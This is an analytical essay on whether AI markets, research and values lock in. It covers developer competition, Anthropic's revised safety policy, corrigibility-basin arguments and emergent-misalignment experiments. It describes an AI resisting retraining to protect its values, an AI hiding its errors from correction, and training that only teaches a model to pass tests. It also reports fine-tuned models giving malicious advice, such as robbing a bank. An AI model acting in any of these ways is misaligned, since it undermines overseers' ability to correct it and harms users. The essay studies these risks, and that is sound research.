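Revenue figures include these slower customers and show how fast spending can shift. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

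OpenAI had a head start, the best-known product and far more users, so a strongly self-reinforcing market should have widened its lead. Instead, Anthropic, the smaller company, grew faster. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts growth at about tenfold a year for Anthropic and three- to fourfold for OpenAI. It also describes a "flywheel" in which revenue pays for computing, which leads to better models and more revenue. Todd expected Anthropic to end up with most of the leading developers' combined revenue, excluding Google. Exact comparisons are difficult because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners and OpenAI does not. Anthropic's growth has since slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when it was larger. One slow quarter is weak evidence, and a shortage of chips can hold back sales. Still, the flywheel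 seems to have mattered less than having a product that businesses wanted.

Falling prices also suggest that customers can leave. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the two quarters. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Some of this drop reflects lower costs, but cheap competitors are also close behind. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two models anyone can download, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

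### Whether companies could drop Chinese models

Models like these come mostly from China. Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives think American companies are becoming dependent on them, and warn that removing them later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The warning relies on the case of telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set aside $5 billion to replace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives a shorter time for AI models, saying that replacing them "can take months of work". The food delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had used 25 families of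 Chinese models, so it was not closely tied to any one of them.

Even if each company can remove a model within months, an economy could take years. A downloaded model can be altered, renamed and built into a product that other companies then build into their own. If four companies in such a chain each need six months, and each has to wait for its supplier to finish, removing the model from all four takes two years. The committees point out that tracing these copies is much harder than finding a piece of equipment.

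China's approach is also partly intended to create lock-in. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as a combination of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers sell at a heavy loss with support from state funds. In the economic models, a sponsor gets a technology past its early disadvantage in the same way. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a developer can't easily take back a model that a customer has downloaded, and Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

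The evidence so far suggests that switching costs are moderate and grow with the number of products built on a model. Those costs can delay a change of supplier, but they didn't stop Anthropic from growing much faster than OpenAI.

### Computing commitments as sunk costs

Companies have begun to commit very large sums to computing. Anthropic's securities filing listed about $895 billion in commitments, most of it for computing and infrastructure. A later filing put the total at $900.9 billion, of which the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualized sales of about $81 billion in October 2026. Another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments falls outside the stated total, according to EconoTimes'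 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Such promises can keep a company on a course it would no longer choose. Suppose a developer is considering a model that would earn $50 million. The computers would cost $100 million and running them another $20 million, so the project would lose $70 million. But if the developer has already signed a contract and must pay the $100 million either way, going ahead leaves it $30 million better off than letting the computers stand idle.

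The result changes if another company would pay $40 million to take over the contract for the computers. The developer should then accept and drop the model. AI chips can run anyone's models, so a single company can get out of a commitment more easily than an airport can move a runway. But if the whole industry lost customers at once, nobody would want the spare capacity, and every developer would have a reason to keep building.

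Large contracts may also help a leader extend its lead. Anthropic told investors that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. That expense was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. A company that sells more can sign bigger long-term deals, pay less for each hour of computing, and undercut smaller rivals.

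A developer has to keep renewing this advantage. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, today's capacity would make up less than 3% of the total in four years. With growth of 50% a year, it would make up about 20%. Commitments that run into the 2030s help a developer only if it ordered the right amount. One that ordered too much would have the highest costs in the industry, and its creditors might sell its capacity to the competitors it had hoped to outspend.

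Spending therefore makes the build-out of AI computing hard to reverse over the next few years, but it has much less effect on which companies will own that computing capacity.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most powerful feedback could come from research. If a developer's AI helps it build better AI, the leading developer might get further and further ahead of the others. The first group of experts in Amadori and colleagues' survey of doctrines expects this to happen.

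The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about fifteen interviews. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On those figures, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

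Both numbers are rough. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research.

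Faster research can widen a company's lead in ability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, six months later. If models improve by 10 points a year, the follower is 5 points behind. If AI speeds up both companies to 20 points a year, the follower is 10 points behind, but it still reaches each level six months after the leader. For the lead in time to grow, the leader must gain something that the follower won't gain when it reaches the same level, such as customers or chips that are no longer available.

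### What a six-month lead is worth

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, a part of research ability that could make the same lead in time more valuable. The model being tested designed each experiment, and a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it. The test used eight open-ended problems in AI research, with up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a group of 24 experts.

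Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human baseline, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The plausible range is 1.15 to 4.4 times. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

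At the earlier rate, a model six months ahead of its rival would have been about 35% more efficient at experiments. At the recent rate, it would be four times as efficient, which is a large advantage if computing limits a company's research.

But the quality of the final results hasn't been improving any faster. It doubled every 14.6 months throughout 2023 to 2026, so a six-month lead means results about a third better. The models reached good solutions much sooner, but the solutions weren't correspondingly better. Among 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, none contained a structurally new component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. When they hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, which is closer to real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure.

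No developer appears to be pulling away from the others yet. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on an index Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By late October 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, and Google was closer to the top than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

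Followers can catch up in ways that don't depend on their own research. The House committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, every advance by the leader also helps its rivals. Rivals can also hire away staff and read published work. So far, these ways of catching up seem to have kept pace with the research feedback. That could change if the leaders stop releasing their best models, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the public gaps cover only models that outsiders can test. A growing lag in months would be much better evidence of a runaway lead than a growing lag in points.

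### A safety pledge that didn't hold

Competition also affects how developers limit their own work. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety measures to the abilities of its models. The company pledged to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and this partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and they are now among eleven companies that have followed Anthropic's example. But governments did less than Anthropic had expected, and tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strictest measures, such as protecting models from the most capable foreign spies, were beyond any single company.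 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The pledge had always been weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote let Anthropic relax its measures if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent measures. They had already thought an actual pause unlikely. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by thezvi describes how many people had nevertheless understood the pledge as binding, and some concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

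Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's old policy started with strict measures and allowed the company to relax them if others were lax. The new one starts with looser measures and adds stricter ones if others do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If every company followed the same policy, none would have a reason to move from its starting point, which would be strict under the old policy and loose under the new one. The results would differ even though the companies were equally willing to match one another in both cases. Anthropic could still become stricter under the new policy, because it also promises to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

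The old pledge also undermined itself by giving the company a growing incentive to decide that a model hadn't reached a threshold. Declaring that it had would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Rising computing commitments would have strengthened this incentive, since a company that stops developing models still has to pay for the chips.

The change matters especially for the research feedback. The new policy sets a threshold at AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. METR estimates that the pace of progress has doubled, but it uses a later baseline and attributes only part of the gain to AI. Its estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, though it suggests the threshold may be close. Anthropic has promised that if it crosses the threshold, it will pursue the goals in its safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals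 and not "hard commitments".

Other parts of the policy have lasted. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and now promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Publishing a safety framework looks the most durable, because California, New York and the European Union have begun to require it. Although Anthropic could give up the pause by itself, a developer would now have to break the law or get it changed to abandon its framework.

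## Whether AI systems' values are drawn toward a stable point

AI systems already help build their successors. If a system's values are slightly wrong, it could either reduce the error in the next system or pass it on and add to it. Some safety researchers think good behaviour has a wide basin of attraction, meaning that such errors will shrink as long as the first system is cooperative enough.

### An AI that wants its errors fixed

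Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the best-known version of this argument. He calls an AI *corrigible* if it helps its overseers find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents that build another agent would want it to share their own preferences, errors included, but a corrigible AI would want its successor to share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. So AIs that start with different errors should all move toward the same acceptable result.

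For example, suppose an AI misjudges what its overseer wants in 10% of cases. Each redesign removes half of the old errors and adds new ones in 1% of cases. The error rate drops to 6%, then 4%, and eventually levels off at 2%. An AI that started at 20% would also end up at 2%. But if AIs with error rates above 30% hid their mistakes, they would never be corrected, so 30% would be the edge of the basin.

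One premise of the argument is that the AI cares about what the overseer wants now, including the overseer's wish to be able to switch it off. Christiano warns that shared long-term goals aren't enough to secure the AI's cooperation, since a slight difference in those goals could turn the AI and the overseer into adversaries.

What overseers want must also be easy to predict in the cases that matter. Christiano thinks an AI can know that people dislike being lied to without a detailed model of human psychology, and he expects smarter AIs to be better at predicting such preferences. That seems right, but an AI can predict what overseers want without caring about it.

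Finally, redesigns must not move the AI out of the basin. Christiano compares its development to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a small misstep does little harm. He admits that some small changes to a mind would still be disastrous, so developers would have to make those changes unlikely. He also says that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations and needs other safeguards.

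The essay *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* goes further and argues that any sufficiently capable AI with nearly the right goals could work out that it ought to learn human values. It would have to be willing to change its goals, even though its present goals would always count against doing so. It would also have to care what people want and be capable enough, with human help, to make more improvements than mistakes. A well-meaning but incompetent AI could therefore be outside the basin. The essay adds that language models pose a particular difficulty because they learn from human writing and may pick up human self-interest from it.

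### Whether human values have a basin too

Overseers can be wrong about their own values. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) points out that they might put too much weight on a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against it, or use new technology to alter their minds in harmful ways. A corrigible AI would help them do what they wanted, so the outcome would be good only if the people and the AI gradually corrected such mistakes together. That requires a broad basin around human values as well as around corrigibility.

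But if human values do have such a basin, an AI designed to learn them directly could also start slightly wrong and end up right. Christiano's argument would then give less reason to prefer corrigibility.

One commenter replied that the basin may be thin in some directions and thick in others. A system that looked for flaws in its own reasoning could converge on good values if it removed mistakes faster than it added them, but someone would have to design it carefully. Wei Dai doubted that humanity would take enough care and said that, by a generous estimate, the equivalent of three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

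Another commenter suggested that people and AI might cooperate sincerely and still end up in any of several stable states, some of them awful. For example, if everyone had an electrode in the pleasure centre of their brain, that state would be stable because nobody would ask the AI to change anything, but it wouldn't therefore be good. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about whether moral reflection converges apply here too.

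### Stability in every direction at once

A ball stays at the bottom of a bowl because the sides slope up in every direction. An AI's values would be stable in the same way only if the AI corrected drift in every direction, and there could be an enormous number of directions, since almost anything it learned might change its values a little. Suppose each direction independently has a 99.9% chance of being one in which the AI would correct the drift. With 1,000 directions, the chance that it would correct drift in all of them is about 37%. With 10,000, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

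A stable point may seem unlikely because something would have to correct drift in every direction. The usual reply is that the directions aren't independent. The ground must rise in every direction from a valley's lowest point, yet valleys are common because the same geological processes shape all their sides. An AI's desire to stay corrigible could similarly oppose every kind of drift at once.

This reply would be much stronger if developers could measure corrigibility. Training reliably reduces a language model's errors in predicting text, even though the model could change in billions of ways, because each error produces a measurable penalty. Nobody has a similar measure for corrigibility, so the AI would have to watch for drift itself, and a change that altered its values might also make it less watchful.

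An AI trying to understand its supervisor better might learn how much the supervisor loves a certain friend. If the AI comes to care about the friend too, and resolves to disobey if the supervisor ever tries to hurt that friend, it is no longer fully corrigible.

Even if a fully corrigible AI would stay that way, a partly corrigible one might not become more corrigible. In the two-basin equation, a system that starts at 0.5 rises to +1 only because the equation has no resting point in between. A partly corrigible AI could get stuck at an intermediate point if its overseers were satisfied with it and it found nothing to fix.

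### When tests stop finding problems

Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) that the idea of a basin mostly describes ordinary engineering, in which people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. That process works only while people can see what is wrong.

Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake a ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can easily fix leaks that appear on the lake. But to prepare for the storm, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, and more tests on the lake won't give them one.

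Developers similarly test an AI while it has little power and hasn't thought much about its own aims. Conditions will be very different once it has run ten large research projects and helped redesign itself. If a test reveals bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train the AI on more examples, but that might only teach it to pass the test, leaving developers without evidence of the problem. The AI can't help much, because it doesn't know how it will change either. Gillen concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail.

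A commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice a conflict as it developed and report it in time. Gillen agreed this might sometimes happen, but expects many such changes to be too quick, as when someone suddenly realises they don't approve of one of their habits. The commenter replied that people often leave a religion in stages, which Gillen accepted as a decent analogy.

I think Gillen shows that passing tests would be weak evidence of a basin, but doesn't show that failure is nearly certain. That estimate comes from imagining flaws that could survive every test, and Gillen admits that this may produce too many far-fetched ones.

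Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, has since accepted much of this criticism. Harms adds that an AI might behave almost corrigibly and still need a completely different design to get any closer. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview, Harms says that essentially nobody has tested the proposal, with no benchmarks or training runs so far. Without such tests, the case for a corrigibility basin is still theoretical.

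### Training the same model ten times

Experiments on existing models address the simpler question of whether training leads to the same behaviour from different starting points. A finished model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that stay the same unless someone trains it further. Its values can therefore last without anything pulling them back, as in the rule dx/dt = 0. Any pull has to come from further training or the model's surroundings.

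van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. All of them used the same collection of English text. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the starting weights and how the text was shuffled. The largest models had 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

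The runs mostly went through the same stages at about the same time and reached similar scores for their size, but they often gave different answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of runs was about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, this means they agreed on about 62%. Two of the ten largest models became unstable during training and finished with unusually low scores.

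This is decent evidence that general ability is drawn toward a stable point, since most random starting points led to about the same level. It is much weaker evidence about values, because the nearest thing to a value that van der Wal and colleagues measured was gender bias. Early in training, the models all suddenly began to favour words for men at around the same stage. The most likely reason is that they were trained on the same text, though the tests of bias were unreliable. A study would have to vary the text as well as the seed to separate the effect of the text from that of the training process.

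### How bad code leads to bad behaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of narrow training could change a model's general behaviour. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little more on a particular task. The training data were 6,000 requests for code, with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

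*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when training gave a model only a score for each answer, with no examples to copy. Such scores carry little information, so the broad change must be easy for training to produce.

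They explain this with *personas*, the characters that a model learns to imitate from human writing. A villain is more likely to write sabotaged code, so training on such code strengthens the villain persona, which also brings out the villain's other behaviour. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the normal model made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models largely removed the malice.

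In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over each run. They looked for a run that learned the bad advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects, and found no meaningful example. They also cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that a broad change in behavior is more stable and easier to reach than one limited to the subject of the training. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of advice, and they acknowledge that all their runs may have reached the same solution.

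Different kinds of bad training also seem to change models in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier work in which separately fine-tuned models shifted in nearly the same internal direction. It adds that the persona is present before any fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment looks like a basin, because many routes lead to it. But shared training data probably determine where that basin is. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models and found internal patterns that caused misalignment. It then searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model that had never read such stories might respond quite differently to training on bad code.

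### How easily the change reverses

If the misaligned state reinforced itself, a little training on good examples shouldn't be enough to undo it. Wang and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on 120 examples of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. Some traces of the earlier training remained. After further training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

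In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested for hysteresis by training a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Just 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice didn't bring it back. At first, the model seemed to have moved into a new state that was hard to leave.

However, the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice did misalign the model again, and the unusually fast recovery largely disappeared. The apparent lock-in had come from the difference in length.

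Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores can change substantially when a different AI judge grades the same answers, or when researchers move the cut-off for a bad answer. The usual score also doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

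So far, models' behaviour seems to depend mostly on their recent training, and neither the good state nor the bad one clearly reinforces itself. But Rao and colleagues mention an argument by Ji and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuned models tend to slip back toward what they learned in their original training on text, and that larger models do so more strongly. If so, models are drawn back toward the habits of the original text, whether those are good or bad.

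These experiments gave the models no practical way to resist retraining. A future AI that could influence its own training might protect its values, which would make them self-reinforcing even if the values of today's models are not.

### Preferences that grow more alike

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued that AI models develop coherent values as they become more capable. They asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate how much each model appeared to value each outcome. More capable models made more consistent choices and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their preferences were also more similar to one another's.

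Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical about such tests. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they found that small changes in how they presented a question could change the values a model seemed to hold. Forced choices can also create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise express. For example, a model that would call two lives equally valuable has to pick one if there is no neutral option.

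Even if the measurements are right, the models' convergence could be explained by shared training data and by developers training their models to behave in similar ways. Two students who use the same textbook will agree more as they learn it better, though neither is drawn toward any view that isn't in the book. Consistent preferences also aren't necessarily stable, because retraining can change them. Mazeika and colleagues themselves used further training to bring a model's preferences closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

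A better test would be to train models on very different text and see whether their preferences still converged. Researchers could also shift one model's preferences, continue its training on unrelated material, and check whether the old preferences came back.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The clearest candidate for an attractor comes from conversations between AI models. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with hardly any instructions, they soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence in 90% to 100% of conversations. Within 30 turns, most had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with expressions of gratitude, Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

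The models' weights don't change during a conversation, but each message affects the next one, so a small bias can build up. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message.

The open-ended conversations all began in much the same way, so they don't show how wide the basin is. Anthropic also ran tests in which the model had a specific, sometimes harmful, task, and about 13% of those conversations still reached the blissful state within 50 turns. That suggests the basin extends well beyond idle chat, though most of the conversations with a task didn't get there. An experimenter could test how strong the pull is by interrupting a blissful conversation with a question about tax and seeing whether the two copies drifted back.

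This is better evidence of a basin than the similarity between models' preferences, because the conversation moves toward the state. But it is a basin for conversations between copies of one model, and that model's training presumably determines where they end up. It also doesn't show that Claude's values change. A copy keeps nothing from the conversation when it starts a new one, and the conversation could affect a later model only if someone saved the transcript and used it for training.

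## Feedback between AI models and their users

Developers train new AI models partly on text that people wrote after talking to older ones, and on people's judgements of which answers are good. If a model shifts its users' opinions, the next model may learn the shifted opinions and pass them on to more people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could eventually fix a whole population in false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

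### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, such as the length of a road. At each step, every person takes a measurement with some random error and hears the AI's current belief, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already contains their own measurements, so they count those measurements twice. The AI then learns from their overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

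Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. If the AI takes no measurements itself, a person's confidence follows this rule:

confidence now = own evidence so far + (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ × confidence two steps earlier

Confidence here means 1 divided by the variance of the belief, so twice as many independent measurements give twice the confidence. The result depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1. Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both weights of 0.1. With 90 people the product is 0.9, so an old measurement loses a tenth of its weight on each round trip through the AI, and after fifty trips only about 0.5% is left. With 110 people it gains a tenth each time, and after fifty trips it has 117 times its original weight. Old measurements then outweigh new ones, so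 beliefs stay near the early measurements. With 100 people the product is exactly 1, and beliefs still converge to the truth, though people become overconfident.

The printed theorem has the wrong symbol. As written, it means that above the threshold each person's private estimate fails to converge to the truth. But a private estimate is the average of that person's own measurements, which always converges to the truth. The theorem must be about people's combined beliefs, which include what they heard from the AI, and the proof in the appendix uses those.

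Under this theorem, the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right number, but its "false" belief may be very nearly true. In the example with 110 people, the frozen belief is about as accurate as an average of 4,600 measurements. If one measurement of the road is typically off by a metre, the group would settle about 1.5 centimetres from the truth. The error is much larger if people make the same mistake early on, perhaps because they all read the same false report. If everyone's first ten measurements were a metre too long and all the later ones were unbiased, the group would stay about 38 centimetres off for good. As in the Pólya urn, early events fix the outcome, and nothing draws the group toward one value over another.

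Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a fairly weak condition, since a large number of users can make up for very little trust. But this assumes that the AI treats each extra user as extra evidence. If it gave all users together no more weight than one person, the product would equal λ₂, and beliefs would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, and note that a poll of five million people may sway someone less than talking with five friends.

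They define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only while trust stays high. If people became more sceptical and the product fell to 0.9, the old evidence would start losing weight again and new measurements would gradually outweigh it. The correction could take about as long as the false confidence took to build up.

### A hundred simulated people

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four claims from a Reddit debating forum, including that population decline is good for future generations and that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the simulated people asked the authority for its view and then updated their own. The authority presented itself as an expert but took its beliefs from the group.

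A stronger model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with the two ends representing opposite extremes. On all four topics, opinions clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg debate, they averaged about 0.5 at the start and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The instructions may explain much of this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, and often that they trusted it highly. The instructions also told them not to call the issue complex and to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, which would push opinions away from the middle. All 100 people were copies of one model, so they probably shared its leanings. They never received new evidence about the topic, so the simulation can't show that their beliefs would have resisted it.

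An earlier version of the simulation produced lock-in by accident. Simulated users added statements to a shared list of 100 and ranked them by importance, and the program deleted any statement ranked below 100th. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the list. This stopped happening when Qiu and colleagues kept the program from deleting statements, so they dropped the design and reported what had happened.

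### What changed when ChatGPT changed

The real conversations come from WildChat, which contains 837,989 chats between 167,062 users and several versions of GPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed nearly 98,000 chats that looked like automated requests and had a language model list the concepts in the rest. They then arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the tips and general ones near the trunk. Users' messages count as diverse if the branches of two concepts chosen at random from them usually meet only near the trunk. The main tests used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

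If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. For these value-laden concepts, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. For all concepts together, it fell in both groups.

Diversity should also start falling faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three such changes in the data. But at the last GPT-3.5 change, only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall, and one pointed upward. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences in language, time and habits. All six measures suggested that version changes reduced diversity, but only two results were significant, and the main measure's wasn't one of them. The measures overlap heavily, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than agreement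 among six separate studies would be.

A new version also differs from the old one in what it does well and what it refuses to do. If it was better at some tasks, people might have asked about those more, which would narrow the range of concepts without any feedback through training. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

Even a definite fall in diversity would not amount to lock-in. Opinions can become more alike because people have learned the truth, or they can become more alike for a few months because of an election. WildChat also records the topics people discussed, which may reveal little about their beliefs. For example, two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate would mention many of the same concepts. To show lock-in, researchers would have to find that a narrower range of beliefs persisted even when people had good reasons to change their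 minds.

Some forces work against the loop. People check facts, and models can learn from sources other than people's opinions, such as maths problems whose answers a computer can verify. Users also find new uses for chatbots, which Qiu and colleagues suggest is one reason diversity sometimes rose.

### Whether AI makes people's work more alike

There is better evidence for the half of the loop in which AI influences people. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the resulting stories more highly, but the stories were more similar to one another.

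de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of this kind and found a small but statistically significant effect. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts it at about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average piece made with AI would be more like other people's than about 63% of pieces made without it. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks such as listing uses for a paperclip.

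Individual tasks vary much more than this average suggests. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an extreme case in which only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, while all of the human ideas were. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports that programmers using AI clustered around a few strategies for algorithms, but found no such effect when they designed whole systems.

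Using a different company's chatbot may not add much variety. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creative tasks to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Turning up the randomness made the chatbots produce nonsense.

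Better instructions seem to increase the variety of a model's ideas more than randomness does. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model to reason step by step raised the number of distinct combinations among 830 ideas from 85 to 152. Also giving it a variety of ordinary personas raised the number to 240. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested a tool that steers a model away from its most common answers, and about two thirds of the 16 participants said they would use its strong setting for several tasks. The sample was small, but the result suggests that some people will choose variety if a product offers it.

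AI affects writing style more clearly than meaning. In a study described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three language models rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50% but mostly preserved their meaning. So people could sound much more alike and still disagree as much as before.

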